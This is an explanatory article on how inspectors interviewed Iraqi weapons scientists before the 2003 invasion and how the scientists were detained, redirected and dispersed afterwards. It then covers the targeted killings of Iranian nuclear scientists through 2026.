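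The Americans had been pressing for interviews abroad since the autumn. Blix worried about the legal and practical problems, according to Foreign Office advice to Blair in November, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. Inspectors might have to take a scientist out of Iraq with many relatives and then hold them all, perhaps indefinitely. The US government conceded that it had not "thought through all these points". In December, as the pressure grew, Blix said publicly that his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were not running a defection agency. ElBaradei wanted to be sure that a scientist who went abroad could either get asylum or go home safely.

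The American case was stronger than Blix's reply suggests. A private interview in Baghdad protected a scientist only until he went home. In his speech to the Security Council on 5 February, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said Saddam had ordered that anyone who agreed to an interview abroad would be treated as a spy. If that was true, asking for volunteers was almost useless, because a scientist who accepted would be showing the police that he wanted to talk. Compulsion might have protected him, because if the inspectors had summoned everyone on a list, no one could have inferred anything from a particular scientist's presence on the plane.

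But the inspectors could not compel anyone. They would have needed the Iraqi government to deliver the scientists, and it could have delayed a particular person or kept back some of his relatives. A scientist taken abroad against his will would also have had little reason to help the inspectors. Blix's position was therefore probably the only workable one for a UN commission, even though it left the scientists' main problem unsolved.

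Relatives were the largest part of that problem. The resolution covered "family members" but did not define the term. A scientist's wife and children could have travelled fairly easily, but parents, brothers and cousins would have been harder to move, and the police could threaten anyone who stayed behind. When American troops emptied Saxony and Thuringia of scientists in 1945, they took about two relatives for each scientist. An Iraqi scientist would probably have needed to bring many more to feel safe, since the government he feared would still be in power. Hussein Kamel had been killed despite a promise of safe return, so a scientist had little reason to trust such a promise.

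These families would also have needed somewhere to live. The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, which passed the US Senate but not the House of Representatives, would have provided 500 visas for scientists with information about Iraq's weapons programmes. That would have been ample for interviews, since UNMOVIC asked for only 54 in all. It would not have been enough to remove all of Iraq's weapons expertise, since UNSCOM had connected 3,500 people with the chemical, biological and missile programmes.

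Even so, under a scheme of this kind, each scientist who took a visa would have given evidence and also put his skills out of Saddam's reach, as David Albright and Kevin O'Neill had in effect proposed five years earlier. This gave the Iraqi government a reason to obstruct interviews abroad whether or not it was hiding weapons, because few governments would willingly let a foreign power preparing to attack them fly out their best engineers.

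### How much a denial was worth

A short example shows why the setting of an interview affects its value as evidence. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has a secret weapons programme. He questions a scientist who would know, and the scientist denies it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives:

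odds of a programme after the denial = odds before × (chance of a denial if there is a programme ÷ chance of a denial if there is none)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the denial provides no evidence. The further it falls below 1, the more the denial should reassure the inspector.

| Setting (illustrative numbers) | Chance of a denial if there is a programme | Chance of a denial if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Inspector's estimate after the denial |
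|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a minder | 99% | 100% | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| Alone in Baghdad, then home | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 47.6% |
| Abroad, with family safe | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 29.0% |

A scientist interviewed beside a minder would deny having a weapons programme to reveal whether or not one existed, so the inspector learns almost nothing. Removing the minder does not help much if the scientist still has to go home to the same police. On these numbers, most of the improvement comes from making him and his family safe. A scientist with no programme to reveal says nearly the same thing beside a minder, in private or abroad. His denial is more convincing abroad because a scientist who knew of a programme would probably have revealed it there.

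A scientist's refusal to be interviewed alone is also weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose 95 percent of scientists would refuse if there were a programme, and 85 percent would refuse even if there were none, because they fear the police or have orders to refuse. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so one refusal would raise an inspector's estimate of the probability that a programme exists from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

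If the thirteen refusals had been independent decisions, the inspector could raise the ratio to the thirteenth power, which would take his estimate to 81 percent. But if one government order produced them all, they are little more evidence than a single refusal. The way the refusals ended in February and March suggests that something like this happened.

Safety abroad does not make every answer reliable either. With the numbers in the last row of the table, 60 percent of scientists would admit to a real programme and 2 percent would invent one, so an admission would raise the inspector's estimate of the probability that a programme exists to 97 percent. If a visa depended on having something to tell, and 20 percent would invent a programme as a result, an admission would raise the estimate only to 75 percent.

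An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball by intelligence services, made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Powell relied on it in his speech to the Security Council. UNMOVIC looked for the laboratories and found none. Blix told Pomper and Kerr, in an interview in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that inspectors had gone to many sites on tips from intelligence agencies, and that a good number of those tips came from defectors. The inspectors found something at only three of the sites, and none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction.

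### How governments read the refusals

On 28 January 2003, before UNMOVIC had held any private interviews, President George W. Bush said in his State of the Union address that Saddam had ordered scientists who cooperated with inspectors to be killed, along with their families. A week later, Powell told the Security Council that Iraqi scientists had been made to sign papers acknowledging that revealing information was punishable by death. Both men presented the intimidation as part of an effort to hide weapons they said Iraq still had. The first three private interviews took place within two days of Powell's speech and did not change the American view.

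According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council in January that interviews with minders were not "without value", but that "a long pattern of refusals" would be hard to explain as anything except intimidation. He was probably right about the intimidation, but it didn't follow that Iraq had weapons. Saddam's government routinely intimidated people, and it could have had other reasons to control what scientists told foreigners.

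Blix and ElBaradei also disagreed about some 3,000 pages of documents that inspectors found at a scientist's home in January. Many were about using lasers to enrich uranium. Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding papers in private houses. ElBaradei thought the documents looked like one man's collection from thirty years of work, and said they added nothing to what the IAEA knew. In June, Blix still considered both explanations possible, although nobody had found a second collection.

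After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so most of the scientists who had denied that Iraq had any, with or without a minder present, had been telling the truth on the main point. Some were still hiding things about the past. UNMOVIC records that Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004, when American-led investigators questioned them, that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. Better interviews before the war might have exposed that lie. But if the inspectors had discovered it without learning the full explanation, they could easily have taken it as proof that the anthrax still existed.

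Blix suggested two reasons why a country without weapons might have behaved as Iraq did. Saddam may have wanted his neighbours to suspect that he still had something, and Iraqi officials may have been too proud to concede more than the resolutions required. Fear of his own government would be enough to make an individual scientist refuse an interview, though neither of Blix's reasons would. UNMOVIC later said that proving a negative is very difficult for any country under inspection and in many cases impossible. It is even harder for a government that has lied before, because inspectors will reasonably discount its later truthful statements.

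Governments could have avoided part of the mistake by treating the refusals as almost no evidence either way. Blix repeatedly warned that "unaccounted for" did not mean "existing", and the same caution applied to testimony. When inspectors could not get a credible answer from a scientist, they were about as uncertain as before. American officials were already almost certain that Iraq had weapons, and anything a scientist said in Baghdad was unlikely to change their minds.

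Several interviews abroad might have led an official to doubt that Iraq had a weapons programme. On the illustrative figures for a scientist who is abroad with his family, an official who began 95 percent sure of a programme would still be 89 percent sure after one denial. After four denials he would be 35 percent sure, provided that the four scientists had not agreed on a story beforehand. Blix thought in June that interviews had been the most promising way forward, but he also said that the regime had cast doubt on the credibility of all of them. UN staff left Iraq on 18 March, before any scientist had gone abroad for an interview, and the invasion began the next day.

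## Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion

The invasion removed the government that Iraqi scientists had feared during their interviews with UN inspectors. American officials could now question anyone they found, for as long as they liked and without a government minder present. But they also announced that people who had worked on weapons of mass destruction might face prosecution, which gave scientists a new reason to hide.

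### Arrest and detention

Before the war, American commanders and intelligence agencies had drawn up a blacklist of more than 300 people to arrest. The top 55 became famous when the army printed their faces on playing cards. The other names were secret, so most scientists could not tell whether soldiers were looking for them. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, admitted in its *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005) that the choice of names was somewhat capricious. The list included technocrats and even opponents of Saddam Hussein, but few people who knew the weapons programmes well. Scientists at almost every level tried to hide, but nearly all the leading ones were eventually caught by the Americans or gave themselves up, many of them expecting to be home soon.

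At first the army and the CIA looked for scientists separately. According to the CIA, US officials soon saw that this was not working and created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003. David Kay, a former nuclear inspector, directed the search until January 2004. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, then took over.

The army held its senior prisoners at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) reports that 105 scientists and officials suspected of weapons work were still detained that spring, but the Survey Group's figure of 105 covers everyone detained from the blacklist, whatever the reason for their arrest. The number of scientists was much smaller, and the Washington Times (2003) put it at eight in December 2003.

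The best-known detainee was Huda Ammash, a microbiologist and a member of the Baath Party's leadership, whom the Americans held from May 2003. They suspected her of restarting Iraq's biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. Rod Barton, an Australian weapons expert who had advised the Survey Group, said there had been no such programme. According to *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* (Hunter and Salama), her lawyer said in August 2005 that he had never had any contact with her. The Americans released her without charge on 19 December 2005, after holding her nearly four times as long as they and the British had held Heisenberg. They released Rihab Taha, a leading figure in Iraq's biological weapons programme before 1991, at the same time.

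Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, a 65-year-old chemistry professor, died in custody. American officials returned his body in early 2004 with a death certificate that listed natural causes. His family commissioned an autopsy, which found that he had died of a blunt head injury, probably from a blow. Barton said other prisoners had arrived at Camp Cropper showing signs of beatings, though he had not seen anyone beaten. The Survey Group maintained that its own interviews were not hostile. Both accounts may be true, because Barton believed the violence happened before prisoners reached the camp.

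Duelfer wrote in March 2005 that the army had detained many of these people strictly because of their part in the weapons programmes. International law lets an occupier intern civilians for pressing security reasons. That could justify holding a weapons scientist for a few weeks while troops searched for anthrax, but two years of detention is hard to justify on that ground when the programme turned out to have ended in the 1990s. Duelfer noted that Iraq Survey Group interviewers had no more questions about weapons and that certain detainees were "overdue for release". Ammash and Taha stayed in custody for another nine months.

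Former inspectors disagreed about whether the scientists deserved punishment. Kay wanted fair trials for senior Baath officials. Scott Ritter, who had worked for UNSCOM, thought Iraqi weapons scientists were no more guilty than those of other countries because they had little choice. Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb in the late 1970s and spent 11 years in prison, where his jailers tortured him and kept him in solitary confinement.

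### Questioning in custody

Most of the technical people cooperated, though those who thought they might face trial said less. Some of the experts who questioned them were former UN inspectors who had known them for years, and several detainees made a particular effort to explain how the programmes had worked.

The Survey Group wasted part of this advantage by changing its staff so often. Some experts came to Baghdad for only a month or two. Many detainees had up to four different interrogators and went through dozens of sessions, often with newcomers who repeated the same questions. The detainees learned what their questioners wanted and settled on a party line that blamed everything on Hussein Kamel, who was dead, or on Saddam's son Qusay. The senior prisoners could also talk to one another, and one of them regularly questioned the others after their sessions.

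The record-keeping was poor too. Interrogators wrote short reports on single topics and did not correct them when a statement proved false. One report included a detainee's praise for another detainee without mentioning that the two were married.

Scientists outside the camp had reason to fear attack. Kay told CNN in October 2003 that one scientist had been killed immediately after speaking to the Survey Group and that another had survived being shot six times. The occupation had ended the threat from Saddam's police, but it could not protect scientists who went home after an interview.

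### Keeping the nuclear teams together

In its main report of September 2004, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons and had not restarted the programmes. It also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of this capability once sanctions ended. He would have needed his scientists for that, and the group's volume on nuclear weapons, *Nuclear*, describes how he tried to keep them.

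The nuclear programme employed several thousand people when it ended in 1991. Its main organization, PC-3, closed in March 1992, and Hussein Kamel distributed the staff among military research centres and factories, often moving whole groups. By 1997 PC-3's chemists were at a company called Ibn Sina, while most of the uranium metallurgists were at another. One scientist said this was meant to keep the teams ready for a new weapons programme. The investigators could not confirm this, since Iraq also needed engineers to repair its power stations and factories.

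Some of the new work, intentionally or not, kept old skills in use. Chemists at Ibn Sina purified phosphoric acid and separated rare metals using methods similar to those for extracting uranium. Universities also took in nuclear staff and equipment, and a few used both to set up laboratories.

Sanctions had ruined scientists' salaries, which made it difficult to keep them. Under a "law of scientific patronage", the government gave key scientists cash twice a year as academic grants. The Survey Group found a list of 136 intended recipients and connected 48 of them with the old weapons programmes. In 1997 a new head of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, ended the extra pay for former PC-3 staff, and by 1999 many scientists were leaving the atomic energy commission. Saddam then forbade them to leave their posts and raised their pay. By then he had money from the UN's oil-for-food programme,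 which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods. Military industry's research contracts with universities rose from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002.

The most suspicious project was a rail gun, a device that fires a projectile with electric current. Khalid Ibrahim Said, who had led the design of Iraq's bomb, started it in 1999, officially to shoot down American and British aircraft. His staff worked with flash X-rays, high-speed photography and very fast switches, all of which are useful in designing nuclear weapons. Said told people he wanted to train a new generation in applied physics. After about three years, their best shot fired a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres a second, roughly the speed of a rifle bullet. Amir al-Sadi, Saddam's former scientific adviser, told investigators that using it against aircraft was a ridiculous idea and that somebody had probably thought it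 up to get money.

Said, who knew most about Iraq's bomb design, reportedly died on 8 April 2003 when he drove through a coalition roadblock, so nobody ever questioned him about the project.

### How much skill was left

The Survey Group judged that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme and the knowledge of its scientists "progressively decayed" after 1991. To make material for a bomb, Iraq would have had to develop and test its centrifuge manufacturing again, build thousands of machines, learn to run them together and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them. The group also found no sign that Iraq could cast and machine highly enriched uranium. Jamal Jafar, who had designed Iraq's most advanced centrifuge, did not believe that the country could have restarted such a complicated effort in the conditions of 2002.

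Al-Sadi thought the younger scientists were worse than their elders. He said they could not tell the difference between showing that an idea works and being able to manufacture it, and he blamed a general decline in Iraqi science under sanctions. The gap between generations fits the argument that weapons expertise depends on tacit knowledge passed from person to person, because the older engineers had no centrifuge plant in which to teach anyone.

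The Survey Group's findings are the best direct evidence on whether expertise decays under inspection and sanctions. Its investigators could visit the factories, read captured files and question the staff twelve years after the work stopped. They inferred the decay mainly from what people said and from the jobs the staff had done since, without measuring anyone's skill. In 2005 they wrote more cautiously that the long break had "probably" weakened those skills.

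Lost skill is also hard to separate from other losses. American bombers had wrecked many of the plants, inspectors had destroyed much of the equipment, and Iraq was poor for most of the decade. Even a fully trained team would have had trouble enriching uranium in those conditions, and Iraq's engineers had never been fully trained. By early 1991 they had run a single centrifuge on a test stand and made a few micrograms of enriched uranium by another method, so they had less skill to lose than the designers at Los Alamos or Livermore. The Iraqi case is therefore weak evidence of how fast an experienced weapons laboratory would decline.

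The witnesses may also be unreliable, because a prisoner who hoped for release had good reason to say that he had forgotten what he knew and that nobody had asked him to retain it. UNMOVIC (2004) noted that the Survey Group named only some of the Iraqis it had questioned and gave no record of their main statements, which makes its conclusions hard for others to check. *Iraq and After* adds that looting and the destruction of records removed much of the other evidence, and that many weapons scientists were still not talking.

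The dispersal of the centrifuge team is better established than the decline of any member's ability, because it has independent support. Before the war, the IAEA had traced the programme's staff and found that most had left the company that succeeded it. The agency relied largely on staff lists and interviews with people who were not in American custody.

Much of the explicit knowledge survived. In mid-2003 Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, gave the Americans some centrifuge parts and a complete set of workable blueprints that he had hidden at his home since 1991. Another scientist had kept reports, foreign patents and a mass spectrometer from Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium with magnets. If sanctions had ended, Iraq could have started again with good drawings, and Obeidi might have saved it a few years by explaining them. It would still have needed a factory and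 a new team.

### Redirection in the former Soviet Union

Even if most of these people could no longer build anything for Iraq, American officials feared they would work for someone else. In June 2003 John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress that the scientists were the biggest threat remaining from Iraq's weapons programmes. His department proposed paying them to do civilian work, as it had done in the former Soviet Union.

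The model for redirection was the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1992. According to Agahi's *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (2026), one of its purposes was to give former Soviet weapons scientists lasting civilian work. Scientists submitted research proposals, American agencies reviewed them, and the State Department funded the ones it selected. For *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), Congress's auditors at the GAO interviewed scientists from 35 projects that had received $7.4 million from the United States, or about $210,000 per project.

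By 2005 American redirection programmes had spent more than $600 million on projects that employed over 58,000 former Soviet scientists, according to figures that Hunter and Salama cite. That is only about $10,000 a person, much of it for part-time work over several years. The money could still make a difference because Russian institutes paid little and sometimes late.

It is hard to tell how much the money achieved. Carrigan notes that government and academic reviews found slow progress in re-employing Russian scientists. Few of them went to hostile states anyway, perhaps because the programmes worked better than the reviews suggest, because the scientists did not much want to go, or both. In a 2003 survey cited by the State Department, 20 percent of Russian scientists with weapons expertise said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq for a year or more, but few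 governments seem to have offered them jobs.

Some expertise may have spread anyway. Western officials suspect that Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet weapons institute, helped Iran's nuclear programme. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denies it and says his work there had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Carrigan identifies a larger gap, which is that Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites while the Americans were paying scientists to stay in Russia.

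### The American centre in Baghdad

On 18 December 2003, eight months after the fall of Baghdad, the State Department announced a two-year programme for Iraq. Boucher (2003), in *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*, says it aimed to keep scientists from working for "countries of concern" and to use their skills to rebuild the country. Jaffe, in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*, puts the funding at $22 million or more. The first $2 million would pay for a six-month search for people and projects, and up to $20 million would follow for reconstruction work.

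The programme was for scientists, engineers and technicians who had worked on nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes and could seriously help another state or a terrorist group. The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program* (2003) lists five projects to start it off:

- six workshops of 100 people each on how the scientists could help rebuild Iraq;
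- six training seminars for 25 to 50 people, on subjects such as testing water and soil;
- interviews by fellow scientists to find out who had relevant skills;
- visits to Basra and Mosul to look for others, particularly biologists;
- a demonstration project to remove salt from water.

A new Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry in Baghdad would run the programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* described it as a change from stick to carrot. An American official told the paper that the department did not want people to be afraid of the programme, but that was hard to expect while Taha and Ammash were still held at Camp Cropper.

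Nobody was sure how many people the American redirection program should reach. UN inspectors had a list of about 3,500, but a former Iraqi official told the Survey Group that Iraq had padded its declarations with unimportant names to confuse the inspectors. He thought that between 600 and 1,100 people had skills specific to banned weapons. *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* (Kerr) reports that redirection officials had identified only 400 to 500 by August 2004.

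In October 2004 a State Department official said the programmes had "identified and engaged" the overwhelming majority of those 400 to 500. Three months later the department's spokesman said it had moved about 120 scientists into other work, according to UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005), so the official must have been including people who had only had a conversation. Four years after that, the total moved into other work was just over 140.

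The later figure comes from the State Department's *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), a leaked secret cable that is the closest thing to an official evaluation. The department had intended scientists to meet, study and work at the Baghdad centre, but its staff had mainly used it to hand out monthly stipends. A villa in the protected Green Zone, which cost about $216,000 a year, was too small for training, and embassy security would not let contractors use it. The two American organizations that ran similar projects elsewhere had only recently allowed their employees to work in Iraq.

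The cable set out plans to close the centre and stop the stipends by March 2010. After that, the department would pay for conferences, training and specific projects, and would include younger scientists who had never worked on weapons but had the relevant skills. The department expected separate funding for Iraq to end by 2014, when its general programmes on biological, chemical and nuclear security would take over.

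On these figures, the programme reached between an eighth and a third of the scientists who mattered, depending on the estimate. Some of them surely needed the stipend, and it let the Americans keep track of them. But as a way to redirect scientists to civilian work, the programme was a poor imitation of the Soviet model. Russia had working institutes and a cooperative government, while looters had stripped many of Iraq's institutes and scientists who took American money risked being shot for it.

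An obvious alternative was to move the scientists out of Iraq. Agres reports in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* that the Senate passed its bill to admit 500 Iraqi weapons scientists on 20 March 2003, the day after the war began. In 2004 David Albright, the former inspector, again urged Washington to move people out. The State Department was trying to discourage them from leaving, because it wanted their help with reconstruction and worried about where else they might go. Arms Control Today's *Securing WMD Expertise* concludes that threat-reduction programmes should put more emphasis on redirection. In Iraq, more money would have helped only if scientists could first be made safe enough to accept it.

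### Dismissals, murders and emigration

Meanwhile, another American policy put scientists out of work. In May 2003 the occupation authority barred senior members of the Baath Party from public employment. Saddam had required party membership for many good jobs, so the ban covered many capable people. Like denazification in Germany, it punished scientists for their politics rather than their weapons work. Those who found government posts often had lesser ones than before. Iraq's new Ministry of Science and Technology took in many former weapons staff, but nobody tried to convert the conventional arms industry as a whole to civilian production.

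Universities had employed weapons scientists in the 1990s and could have done so again, but campuses had become dangerous. The higher education ministry announced in September 2005 that gunmen had murdered 146 university professors in two years. An engineering professor in Baghdad counted at least 58 professors and 150 doctors killed. Newspapers had reported the deaths of more than 1,000 professionals and intellectuals by March 2004, a figure the Survey Group repeated without vouching for it. These counts cover different groups and none is reliable, but all indicate many killings.

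There is little sign that the killers were mainly after weapons knowledge. Their victims included teachers of history and Arabic. Kidnappers wanted ransoms, and one kidney specialist allegedly paid $1 million. Insurgents attacked people who worked with the Americans, and one Iraqi analyst blamed Iranian-backed militias that held professors responsible for teaching Saddam's version of events. Any of these groups could threaten a former weapons scientist.

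Many scientists left Iraq. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who had run the nuclear programme and helped rebuild Iraq's power stations and refineries after the 1991 war, moved to the United Arab Emirates. The Iraq Survey Group expected most emigrants to prefer the West, where many had studied or had relatives, or Arab countries with civilian jobs.

### Who sold weapons skills

The most worrying report was that Modher Sadeq-Saba al-Tamimi, the head of Iraq's long-range missile programme, had fled to Iran by the end of 2003. The Survey Group mentions an allegation that an Iraqi Shia party smuggled an unnamed rocket scientist to Iran at the request of Iranian intelligence. This may be the same case. Newspapers reported that other scientists had gone to Syria and Sudan. As of March 2005, the Survey Group had no reports that any foreign government had recruited an Iraqi to work on banned weapons.

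Kay and Ritter both doubted that anyone would want Iraq's weapons scientists. A government that hoped to enrich uranium could get far better technology from A. Q. Khan's network than from Iraqis who had never managed it, and most neighbouring countries were by then at least as advanced as Iraq.

Insurgents were more likely buyers of weapons expertise. The Survey Group knew of only one scientist from the old programmes who had helped them. Several other Iraqis with ordinary training in chemistry or biology had also helped, and one group had set up laboratories around Baghdad to make chemical weapons. These efforts produced little, but they suggest that a list of former weapons scientists was the wrong place to look for people who might make a crude chemical shell.

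The Survey Group had good reason to think the risk was small, but it could no longer check. It had stopped visiting sites in November 2004 because of the violence, and its last interviews on the subject were with prisoners at Camp Cropper and officials of one Iraqi agency. A scientist who had joined the insurgents would not have been in either group. In January 2015 the US military announced that an air strike near Mosul had killed Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer for Islamic State who had once worked in Saddam's chemical programme. The military said he had joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005.

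## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Israel killed at least eleven senior Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and more died after Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. Nobody occupied Iran or made it surrender, so the attackers had none of the powers that the Allies had in Germany or the Americans had in Iraq after 2003. They could kill scientists, threaten their colleagues and recruit informants, but they could not detain scientists, question them or decide where they worked next, and Iran could still employ the survivors. When Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the second war on 15 June 2026, AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) noted how rapidly Iran had replaced the leaders it lost.

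Governments also disagreed about whether there was a weapons programme to stop. Iran had run one, the Amad Plan, until 2003. Many of its staff moved to SPND, a defence research organization that Western governments regard as the plan's successor. Iran says it has never wanted a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had found no evidence that it was building one. If it was not, the scientists were at most maintaining an ability that Iran had not decided to use.

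### Killings before 2025

The first suspected victim was Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in Shiraz in January 2007, possibly of gas or radiation poisoning. According to *Assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists*, nobody has confirmed that he was murdered. In January 2010 a bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a particle physicist, in Tehran. Majid Shahriari, an expert on how neutrons move through materials, died that November when a bomb attached to his car exploded. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, another nuclear physicist, narrowly survived an attack the same year. Two more scientists had died by 2012. Most observers blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility.

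The death toll depends on who is counted. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* counts ten deaths between 2007 and June 2025 among scientists involved in the nuclear programme. In *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (July 2025), David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security counts six deaths among people associated with weapons work.

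Alimohammadi and Shahriari had helped to plan how Iran would preserve its weapons expertise. Israel stole much of the Amad Plan's archive from Tehran in 2018. The stolen files include notes of meetings held over eight days in August and September 2003, when the programme's leaders were under orders to shrink it. They divided the work into a covert part and an overt part that universities could explain as something else. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist, told the others that staff numbers would not fall. Alimohammadi wanted every record collected and "quality staff" kept. The notes show that the managers intended to preserve expertise, whereas investigators in Iraq never established whether Hussein Kamel had moved his nuclear teams to civilian companies for that purpose.

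Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the Amad Plan and then founded SPND, died on 27 November 2020 when a remote-controlled machine gun fired on his car. An editor's note to Tobey (2020), *Overview*, cites a Washington Post report that his death would have little effect on the current programme. Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran’s Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, thought the main purpose of the killing was to keep Iran from negotiating with the incoming American president, Joe Biden.

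Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing, Iran's parliament passed a law that, according to Agahi, required the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, install more advanced centrifuges and restrict the IAEA's monitoring unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. The killing helped the bill's supporters, but it was not the only cause, since deputies had been considering the bill for months and the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement two years earlier. The killing did not slow the centrifuges, which did not depend on Fakhrizadeh.

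The killings also gave Iran an argument for keeping scientists away from inspectors. The IAEA had wanted for years to meet Fakhrizadeh. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran’s nuclear scientist will undercut US national* (2020), Iranian officials refused, saying that talking to the agency could lead to his assassination. In 2011 Iran named Asghar Hashemitabar, a detonation expert, to the agency but would not let it question him. Israel killed him in 2025. Iraqi scientists had feared their own government when inspectors asked for them, whereas Iran could point to a danger from abroad. Iran's argument may have been a convenient excuse, but it was hard to dismiss by the end of 2020.

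### The attacks of June 2025

An Israeli commander who helped plan the next attack told FRONTLINE's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that his colleagues had started with about 100 scientists and narrowed the list to the most valuable. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, they had marked ten men by November 2024 and followed their routines for months. Earlier attackers had struck scientists on their way to work, and these men apparently thought they were safe at home. In the early hours of 13 June, Israel hit nine of them in their homes almost simultaneously so that none could warn the others.

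Published counts of the scientists killed in June 2025 differ because they cover different people. The Israeli military announced nine deaths on 14 June (IDF, 2025) and later extended its list to eleven names. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said in an interview on 23 June that Israel had killed at least 14 physicists and engineers (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, Arab News, 2025). The Institute then added eight names from Iranian media to the military's eleven, for a total of 19, or "almost 20".

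The eleven are the best guide to what a weapons programme would have lost, because the Institute could not connect any of the other eight with SPND or the Amad Plan. The eight include an antenna specialist, an AI researcher who died after a building opposite his home exploded, and Hashemitabar's wife. One of the eight, Ali Bekai Karimi, may be the same man as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, one of the eleven, since their names are so similar.

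Nine of the eleven scientists had worked on the Amad Plan, all had some connection with SPND, and six had been senior managers there. Their skills suited work on an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core from all sides at once and a small device at the centre, the neutron initiator, releases neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. Six were experts on explosives or on setting them off at many points together, and four were experts on neutron initiators. Four knew how to measure what happened in a test, and at least three could simulate one on a computer.

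The eleven scientists had an average age of 60. Iran would have lost most of them to retirement within a decade or so, but they were among the few who had done the Amad Plan's experiments themselves. A designer that age is often most useful as a teacher, and ten of the eleven held university posts, including five at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran.

Israel also targeted written knowledge, destroying a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of what was apparently SPND's headquarters. It is not publicly known whether Iran has other copies.

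### The war of 2026

The second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to CTech, the strikes also killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, and Reza Mozafari-Nia, who was also linked to it. In late March an air strike on the city of Borujerd killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family. Ynet News' *IDF strikes infrastructure in Iran* reports that Fouladvand had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife.

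Some of the victims in 2026 were much more obscure. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev looked for information about Mohammad Reza Kia, who was buried in northern Iran in late March. They found a few research papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives and laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them".

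There is no published list for 2026 like the one for 2025. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced on 24 March that Israel had killed two more scientists in recent days, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026). In a speech on 9 July, he said Israel had killed 20 nuclear experts over the past year, according to CCTV's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026). That total could consist of the military's figure of eleven for 2025 and about nine killed since, but the report does not break it down.

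The attackers also did more damage to the places where scientists worked. According to The Jerusalem Post, satellite images show that they concentrated on weapon-development sites and did little new damage to enrichment plants. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) reports an Iranian science ministry official's estimate of about $1.9 billion in damage to 44 scientific and higher education centres. Press TV is state media, but the universities did suffer losses, since Israel had said it was aiming at the places that trained replacement scientists.

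The June deal did not end the attacks. Iran's health ministry said American strikes killed 50 people between 6 and 18 July, according to Press TV's *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent US attacks* (2026). Strikes were still killing Iranian soldiers in early September, according to Shorouk News' *ارتفاع عدد القتلى العسكريين الإيرانيين جراء غارات الأسبوع الجاري إلى 13 قتيلا* (2026).

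In October, satellite images showed people clearing rubble and repairing damage at Min-Zadai, a suspected weapons site near Tehran that Israel had bombed in March. ynet's *תמונות הלוויין חשפו* (2026) treats the work as a possible attempt to regain the ability to develop a weapon. *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) reports that in November Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, said the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran still had what it needed to rebuild.

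### Whether Iran can replace the dead

The Institute disputes the common saying that knowledge cannot be destroyed, because people can forget, lose or suppress it. It argues that in a programme as secretive as Iran's, probably only a few people knew the latest work in full and how the parts were meant to fit together. Their successors will start with less information, less experience of managing such a project and a greater chance of being killed. Iran coped with the earlier, isolated killings, but the Institute expects recovery from these to be far harder and slower.

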